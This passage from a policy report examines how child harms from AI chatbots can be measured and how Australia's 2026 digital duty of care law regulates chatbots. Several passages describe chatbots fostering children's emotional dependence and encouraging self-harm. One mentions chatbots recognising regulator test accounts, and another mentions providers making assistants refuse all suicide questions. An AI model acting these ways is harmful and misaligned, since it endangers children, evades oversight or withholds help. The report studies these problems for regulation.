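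These headline figures measure use rather than harm. A child who talks to a chatbot for company may be harmed, helped or neither. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) comes closer to identifying children at risk. In that British study, 12% of children who used chatbots said they did so because they had nobody else to speak to. Half of the vulnerable children who used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all child users. But lonely children may seek out chatbots, so a link between loneliness and chatbot use does not show that chatbots cause loneliness.

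Survey estimates of how many young people use companion chatbots vary widely, probably mostly because the surveys define companions differently. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, while the eSafety Commissioner's *Talking to machines* put the figure for Australian children at 8%. Common Sense Media described companions as digital friends or characters, but its definition could also include personal conversations with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. eSafety asked about companions separately from assistants, which most Australian children had used.

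Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
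| eSafety, February to March 2026 | 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion, as distinct from an assistant | 8% |
| Ofcom, winter 2025 to 2026 | British AI users aged 8 to 17 | Used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | 11% |
| Ofcom, published November 2026 | British chatbot users aged 8 to 17 | Used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% |

The last two rows cover only children who use AI. In Ofcom's winter survey, only 56% of children had used AI, so the 11% of users who had treated it as a friend amounted to about 6% of all children. Ofcom worded the two questions differently, so the drop from 11% to 9% does not show that companionship became less common.

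The Australian figure of 8% represents about 156 children. If half of them reported a bad experience, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points in either direction. Researchers can get more detail by recruiting only users, although such a survey cannot show what share of all teenagers use companions. *Do AI Companions Understand?* (McStay and Bakir, 2026) surveyed 1,009 British companion users aged 13 to 18 and concluded that most British teenagers believe AI companions can think or understand. This matters for laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, because a teenager can know this and still believe that it understands them.

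Some surveys ask directly about bad experiences. In Common Sense Media's survey, about a third of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. The cause could have been a sexual message or just an odd reply, so the figure is hard to compare with any legal requirement.

### Counting design changes

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code by counting changes to products. Steve Wood's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024) recorded 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The companies announced 42 of these in 2021, more than in any other year. Companies had to comply with the code from September 2021.

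The timing is fairly good evidence that the code influenced the companies, especially where they changed defaults that it addresses. But they were also under pressure from an international scandal that began in autumn 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's research on Instagram and teenagers. Wood had been a deputy commissioner at the ICO, which wrote the code, and published the study through a research centre that 5Rights, Baroness Kidron's charity, helps to run. These ties are a reason to have someone else repeat the count, though they don't make it wrong.

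A count of announcements cannot measure harm because it gives every change the same weight. Making teenagers' accounts private by default can affect millions of children, while a new parental control affects only families who find it and turn it on. A company could also split one improvement into three announcements, or reverse an earlier improvement without announcing it. The count would also include features that may not work as announced, such as OpenAI's warnings to parents, which often failed to arrive when Common Sense Media tested them.

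To connect a design change to harm, a researcher would need to know how many children received it, whether it worked and what happened to them afterwards. Wood's count covers four large technology companies and mostly concerns social media and video, so it is also weak evidence of how the code affects a chatbot's replies.

### A rare harm in a survey

Most of the harms that led to chatbot laws are much rarer than online bullying. Suppose that each month chatbots encourage one in 5,000 children to hurt themselves. In a country with 5 million children, that is 1,000 children. A new law that halved the rate would be a great success, sparing 500 children a month.

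A survey of 1,600 children, about the size of Ofcom's, would find an average of 0.32 cases before the law and 0.16 after it. The chance that neither survey would find any cases is 62%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, researchers would need to survey about 235,000 children each time.

Wrong answers are an even bigger problem. If only 0.5% of children ticked the box by mistake or as a joke, the survey would record eight false cases, about 25 times the expected number of real ones. A larger sample would not fix this because the number of false answers would grow with it. Some harmed children might also not report it, particularly if a parent was in the room.

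Surveys can still measure common experiences, such as whether children use chatbots daily or have seen a reminder to take a break. They do this best when the questions are about something recent and specific. To answer "Has a chatbot ever harmed you?", a child has to decide what counts as harm and what caused it. "Did a chatbot ask you to stay when you said goodbye?" is a better question because it describes an event that researchers can also test for.

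Repeated surveys are also harder to interpret when products and laws change together. A child who used ChatGPT in both 2025 and 2026 probably talked to different models, under different age rules, while several governments were putting pressure on OpenAI. Such changes can also make a survey impossible to repeat. A UK survey series estimated how many children used a false age on their online profiles. Its organisers cancelled the fifth wave because changes to services and Ofcom's own children's codes had made the method unworkable, according to Ofcom's *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*.

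### What would make countries comparable

Regulators in different countries could start by asking children of the same ages the same questions in the same month. Ofcom's *Children's experiences of using online services* provides the questionnaires and data files for its tracker survey, so another country could copy it. A useful version for chatbots would record which product a child used and for what purpose, without expecting the child to know whether the product legally counts as a companion.

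eSafety's survey could serve as a baseline for Australia because it ended on 4 March 2026, five days before the chatbot code came into force. The baseline is imperfect because some companies had already changed their products, but repeating the same questions would show whether children's use had changed. Asking them in New Zealand too would give some idea of what might have happened without the code.

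Measurements that do not depend on memory would also help. Ofcom installed software on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and recorded which services they visited over 28 days. The software can show that a child spent an hour on a companion app, but not whether the conversation was about homework or suicide. Ofcom began this monitoring in October 2025, after the children's duties took effect, so it has no earlier data for comparison. In June 2026, Ofcom announced that it also planned to observe what social networks show to accounts registered to fictional 13 to 17-year-olds. This method can measure what a service offers a child, but not how many real children see it.

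The numbers needed to measure rare harms exist only in companies' records. Each provider would have to report, by country and month, how many conversations it had with users under 18, how many of those involved self-harm, and how many of the self-harm conversations included a reply that violated a shared standard. It would also have to report when it changed the model or its safeguards. Independent reviewers would need to check a random sample that includes conversations the company's software had not flagged, because the software's mistakes could otherwise distort the results.

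Researchers could check those figures by asking families to donate chat histories with names removed. Volunteers would not represent all children, and few families would want to share their child's worst conversations. But a donated history would show what the chatbot wrote, which a child answering a questionnaire four weeks later may not remember.

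## Why Australia replaced its codes with a duty of care

Australia decided to replace its industry codes before anyone had measured how well they worked on chatbots. Parliament passed the digital duty of care on 25 November 2026, less than nine months after the chatbot code came into force. According to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026), the new law will replace the industry codes and standards. It will also allow chatbots to be examined in ways the codes did not.

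### The government's reasons

Delia Rickard finished her review of the Online Safety Act in October 2024, almost a year before the eSafety Commissioner registered the chatbot codes, so she was not judging those codes when she argued for a duty of care. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* summarises two of her arguments. She wanted a service's obligations to depend on how many people use it and how risky it is. She also thought a duty would bring Australia closer to the main overseas regimes, which would make compliance cheaper for international companies.

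The second argument is weak for chatbots because their providers have no common overseas regime to follow. The UK's duty does not yet cover an assistant without search or sharing features, and American states mostly rely on specific rules.

Ministers put more weight on prevention. "If you build it, you should be responsible for its risks," Anika Wells, the communications minister, told reporters. The codes also required providers to assess risks, but each provider then followed a fixed list of measures for its risk tier. Under a general duty, providers must also deal with serious risks that the list doesn't cover.

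*Digital duty of care summary of consultation outcomes* (Australian Government, 2026) records that safety groups and experts named addictive design and algorithmic amplification among the main risks and wanted services to switch protections on by default. Most of these concerns were about social networks. A Senate committee came closest to judging a code when it examined the search engine code alongside the under-16s social media ban. It recommended a digital duty of care, and the Australian Government (2026) agreed.

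Australia's decision does not show that the chatbot codes had failed, and it is weak evidence about how chatbot companies behave under a code. The Australian Government consulted on its duty-of-care model from November 2025 to January 2026, before the chatbot code came into force in March, and no provider had been required to submit a Code report by the time Parliament voted. The codes did have gaps visible in their text, such as the lack of a rule on emotional dependence, and a government can reasonably act on those without waiting for data.

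### From an extra layer to a replacement

In its May 2026 consultation paper, the government initially proposed keeping the codes as a baseline beneath the duty. As late as July, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' briefing *Digital duty of care* (2026) called the duty "another layer in an expanding regulatory framework".

The Australian Government's draft bill of 8 September, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would repeal the scheme for codes and standards. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) notes that the bill would also remove the Basic Online Safety Expectations, on which eSafety had based its questions to companion app providers.

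Repealing the codes spares companies two overlapping sets of rules, but it removes some requirements that are easy to check. For example, search engines must currently put a mental health referral above the results of a search about suicide. After the repeal, unless a new rule requires the referral, eSafety might have to argue that leaving it out breaches the general duty.

The public had two weeks to comment on the draft bill, about half as long as the industry associations had allowed for their draft codes. Parliament then passed the bill in just under six weeks.

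| Date in 2026 | Step | What it meant for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Government publishes the draft | A general duty would replace the codes |
| 15 October | Government introduces the bill | Chatbots covered, with penalties of up to A$109.2 million |
| 28 October | House of Representatives passes it with 23 amendments | A new clause on emotional intimacy and dependence |
| 25 November | Parliament passes it | A right to sue, and fines of up to 5% of global revenue |

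The opposition Coalition was against the bill, so the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. The Greens obtained the right to sue in return.

### What providers must do

Online platforms must ensure a safe online environment in which Australians are "protected from seriously harmful material and conduct" (quoted in The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?*, 2026). The September draft required companies to do this "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament later amended the bill, so the draft may not match the law in every detail.

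The draft's definition of "reasonably practicable" closely follows Australian workplace safety law. A company weighs how likely a harm is, how serious it would be, what the company knows or ought to know about it, and whether there are suitable ways to reduce it. It then considers whether their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The draft adds a similar test for privacy.

Suppose a provider's own tests show that its chatbot fails in one in seven long conversations about self-harm. The harm is serious and the provider knows about it. If a better filter would halve the failures for A$1 million a year, a large provider would struggle to argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate. If the only remedy were for staff to read every conversation, the provider could reasonably object to both the cost and the loss of privacy.

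The phrase "ought reasonably to know" makes outside tests more useful. If a university publishes a test in which a chatbot encourages a child to starve, the provider can't easily claim ignorance, even if it never ran such a test. The result may not prove a breach, but it helps establish what the provider should have known.

According to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026), the law requires annual written risk assessments. The draft also required one before any change that could add new risks. It required companies to record how effective they expected each safeguard to be and why, and to give the assessment to eSafety within 30 days of a request.

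This is still process evidence, but it can give a tester something to check. If a company writes that it expects a filter to catch 99% of suicidal messages, eSafety can compare that prediction with what the filter catches. A weakness is that the company first decides whether a new model could add risks, as companies do in the UK.

The draft had no equivalent of the UK's safe harbour. The Commissioner could publish guidelines, but following them did not guarantee compliance.

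### The clause on emotional dependence

The September draft did not mention emotional dependence on chatbots. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, had been campaigning for early action, which she called in June a chance to "get ahead of the curve on AI" (Chaney, *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia’s under-16 social media ban*, 2026). On 27 October Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that stories about people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a wake-up call for MPs. The House passed the bill with Chaney's amendment the next day.

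Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes the clause from the Guardian. As the House passed it, the clause has two parts, and a chatbot must meet both. It must simulate intimacy with a child, and it must also encourage the child to depend on it, or foster such dependence, "in place of human relationships". Stan writes more broadly that the final law will bar chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children may still use chatbots.

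The amendment adds this behaviour to the harms that services must protect children from. The reasonably practicable test should therefore apply, and one bad reply would not automatically be a breach.

A tester posing as a 14-year-old might tell a chatbot that she would rather stay home with it than go to a friend's party. If the chatbot replies that it loves their evenings together and that her friends will never understand her as it does, it seems to meet both parts of the clause by simulating intimacy and encouraging dependence. If it says it loves talking to her but she should go to the party, it simulates intimacy without encouraging dependence. An unemotional assistant that answers a lonely child for five hours every night might foster dependence without simulating intimacy, so the clause might not cover it.

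Testers can recognise encouragement in a chatbot's words, but establishing that a chatbot has fostered dependence is much harder because it requires knowing how a real child's life changed over weeks or months.

### Fines and lawsuits

The draft set the maximum penalty at 60,000 penalty units, twice the maximum under the codes. The law firm Lander & Rogers valued this at A$21.84 million. A court can order a company to pay five times as much, which is the A$109.2 million reported in Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. The deal with the Greens added an alternative maximum of 5% of global revenue. Wells said this was between Canada's 3% and the EU's 6%, and noted that European courts tend to impose less than the maximum.

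For a company with revenue of A$10 billion, a fine of 5% would be A$500 million, about nine times the current maximum under the codes. A 5% fine would reach A$2 billion only if a company had revenue of at least A$40 billion, though ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) warned of multibillion-dollar fines. The fixed amount is the greater threat to a small companion app.

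The draft also let a court fine a company for breaching the duty itself, whereas under the codes a company risked a penalty only if it disobeyed a direction from eSafety. For smaller cases, the draft allowed infringement notices, which are fines a company can pay to avoid going to court. At the current value of a penalty unit, these fines would be A$218,400 for each alleged breach.

Individuals and groups will be able to sue companies that breach the duty, and an external complaints body will offer a faster route. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) describes better access to compensation as one of the law's aims. Group lawsuits could also produce better evidence than one person's case. If 500 families sued together, their chat histories could show whether the same failure kept happening.

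### Where the four test services fall

Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among the companies the law covers. Kate Chaney's *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026) recounts that six ministers had promised in August to put AI companies under the duty. The draft kept the catch-all category of designated internet services, which already includes most standalone chatbots. It also allowed for harm from conduct that no user engaged in, a description that fits a chatbot's own replies.

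| Test service | Under the codes | Under the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, with or without web search | Chatbot measures apply unless the provider can show that its risk is immaterial | Covered |
| Companion app | Covered, often in the highest risk tier | Covered, with the dependence clause especially relevant |
| Chatbot in a social network | Companion rules apply only if the feature is designed to simulate a personal relationship | Covered, whatever its intended purpose |

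Low-risk services fall outside the law, and Wells gave a café's website as an example. The draft let the minister exempt services that pose little risk or that few Australians use. The second ground could be a problem for chatbots because a companion app with 500 Australian users and no filters might qualify, although the minister would have to consider the Commissioner's advice before exempting it.

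### What test accounts could reveal

The law will let eSafety use test accounts under invented identities, which the draft called sock puppet identities. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists these identities among the bill's key provisions.

Campaigners already pose as children to test chatbots, but they have little power to follow up on what they find. When Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's warnings to parents often failed to arrive, it could not make OpenAI hand over records that might explain why. eSafety could demand an explanation and, under the draft, direct the company to fix the fault.

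The codes rely on an age check to protect children from the riskiest chatbots. eSafety could use test accounts to see what happens after a child gets past it. It could open 20 accounts as 14-year-olds and 20 as adults, hold the same conversations on each, and find out whether the chatbot treats children differently. It could also keep the accounts open for months, because OpenAI's age estimates depend partly on how long an account has existed, and companion apps may behave differently once they have built up memories of a user.

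Suppose a chatbot encourages dependence in 30 of 300 independent test conversations. eSafety directs the company to fix the problem and then runs another 300 conversations of the same kind. If none fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. eSafety could compare that bound with a failure rate it set in advance. The codes have no comparable procedure, because providers do any required testing of the model themselves and have no pass mark to meet.

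Test accounts can't show how often real children have such conversations. Companies might learn to recognise eSafety's accounts from their internet addresses or unusually tidy scripts, and eSafety would need to keep some scripts secret so that companies could not train for them.

### What access to data could add

The draft provided for schemes to give approved online safety researchers access to data. It also defined an Australian university, which suggests that academics would be the main users. Companies that broke the data access rules could face penalties.

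The codes do not require providers to report how many children use a chatbot, how many of their conversations concern self-harm or how often the safeguards fail. Researchers could combine such data with test results to estimate how many real conversations go wrong. If a chatbot mishandled 2% of test conversations in which a child gradually revealed depression, and the company reported 50,000 similar conversations a month, about 1,000 of them would probably go wrong each month, assuming the test resembles real use.

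Finding out what a filter misses would take a lot of data. Imagine that a filter correctly flags 495 suicidal messages in a million and raises 10,000 false alarms. Researchers don't know how many suicidal messages are among the other 989,505. They read 3,000 of these at random and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged messages could still be suicidal, or about 990. The filter's recall, the share of suicidal messages it catches, could therefore be as low as:

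495 ÷ (495 + 990) = 33%

If the researchers checked 60,000 unflagged messages and again found none, the upper bound would fall to about 50 missed messages and the lowest likely recall would rise to about 91%. But reading that many private messages would be a serious intrusion. Researchers would probably need software to remove names and pick out likely cases, and they would have to test that software too.

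The scheme's usefulness will depend on the data access rules. Rules designed for social networks might give researchers counts of posts and views, which would be almost useless for studying chatbots. Researchers need samples of conversations, a record of which model wrote each reply, and the dates when the company changed its safeguards.

### A common test for every provider

The September draft would also give the Commissioner two less prominent powers that could matter as much as the test accounts. She could choose the "standards, benchmarks or other metrics" that companies must use in their risk assessments, and she could require transparency reports on how a company performed against a chosen benchmark. eSafety could therefore make the providers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI run the same test and count failures the same way, which no regulator appears to have done.

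The Commissioner could publish these reports after removing personal information and anything whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to support a legal claim for breach of confidence. This is better for outsiders than the rule for Code reports, which requires eSafety to keep confidential anything the provider marks as confidential.

Each report had to cover at least six months. A provider might replace its model twice in that time, and the average results could hide one version's high failure rate. eSafety could ask for separate results for each model. It would still have to decide whether to set a pass mark, because a common benchmark shows which chatbot fails most often but does not establish what failure rate is reasonably practicable.

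### Objections and replies

UTS criticised the September draft as too narrow, because the draft's idea of a safe online environment was unlikely to cover risks to democracy, media freedom or fundamental rights. But most of the political opposition came from people who thought the bill went too far.

Writing for an American technology think tank, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argued in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that overly broad definitions would complicate compliance. The draft gives their argument some support, since it covered any material or conduct that "could inflict serious harm to a child", and a cautious company might apply this to a truthful answer about drugs. By November the bill had a category of excluded material, under which the Senate committee discussed public health, harm reduction, public interest and religious material.

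The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Digital Duty of Care* warned that companies facing fines would remove lawful expression to be safe. Albanese told Parliament that the law would let Australians, rather than someone in the United States, decide what they see. His reply is reasonable for social media feeds, which users will be able to change, but it does not help an adult whose chatbot refuses to answer. A provider could reduce its legal risk by making its assistant refuse every question about suicide, including those from a parent trying to help a child.

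The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* objected that the draft gave the communications minister too much power. The minister could add new kinds of harm without another act, but had to consider the Commissioner's advice first. Either house of Parliament can also normally strike down rules of this type, a power it does not have over industry codes.

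Rules that protect only children also create a privacy problem, because a provider has to work out who is a child. The Senate committee considered the privacy and security risks of age checks and their effect on access to lawful services. A provider could avoid some checks by applying the limits on emotional intimacy to everyone, but adults who want a companion chatbot would then lose access to one. The draft at least made privacy part of the test for what a provider must do.

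Johnson and Ambrose also argued that the enforcement powers threaten encryption. This is a serious concern for private messaging services but much less so for most chatbots, whose providers already process messages in readable form to generate replies. Johnson and Ambrose's warning about frivolous lawsuits is more relevant to chatbots, since any chatbot used by millions of people will sometimes give a terrible answer. If the reasonably practicable test applies in these lawsuits, one such answer will not be enough for a plaintiff to win.

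Undercover accounts involve deception by a public authority, so they need clear limits. On a social network, an account posing as a teenager might befriend real teenagers. An account that talks only to a chatbot is easier to justify because it deceives no other users.

### The codes' last year

The duty takes effect in a year, according to Stan. The draft set both the start of the duty and the repeal of the codes for the day after a twelve-month period beginning with royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an act. On this timetable, the codes will remain in force until at least 25 November 2027. Companies normally remain liable for breaches committed before a repeal, so eSafety's case against Telegram should be able to continue.

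eSafety cannot request Code reports from chatbot providers until March 2027, so each provider may write only one before the codes disappear. Companies also have less reason to invest in measures that apply only under the codes, although good filters and age checks should still be useful under the duty.

The delay gives researchers another chance to run a before-and-after test, since nobody published one when the chatbot code began. This time the test would compare a code with a duty of care in the same country. The main complication is that companies may change their products worldwide in response to Adam's Law, most of which takes effect in California in July 2027, between the two rounds of testing.
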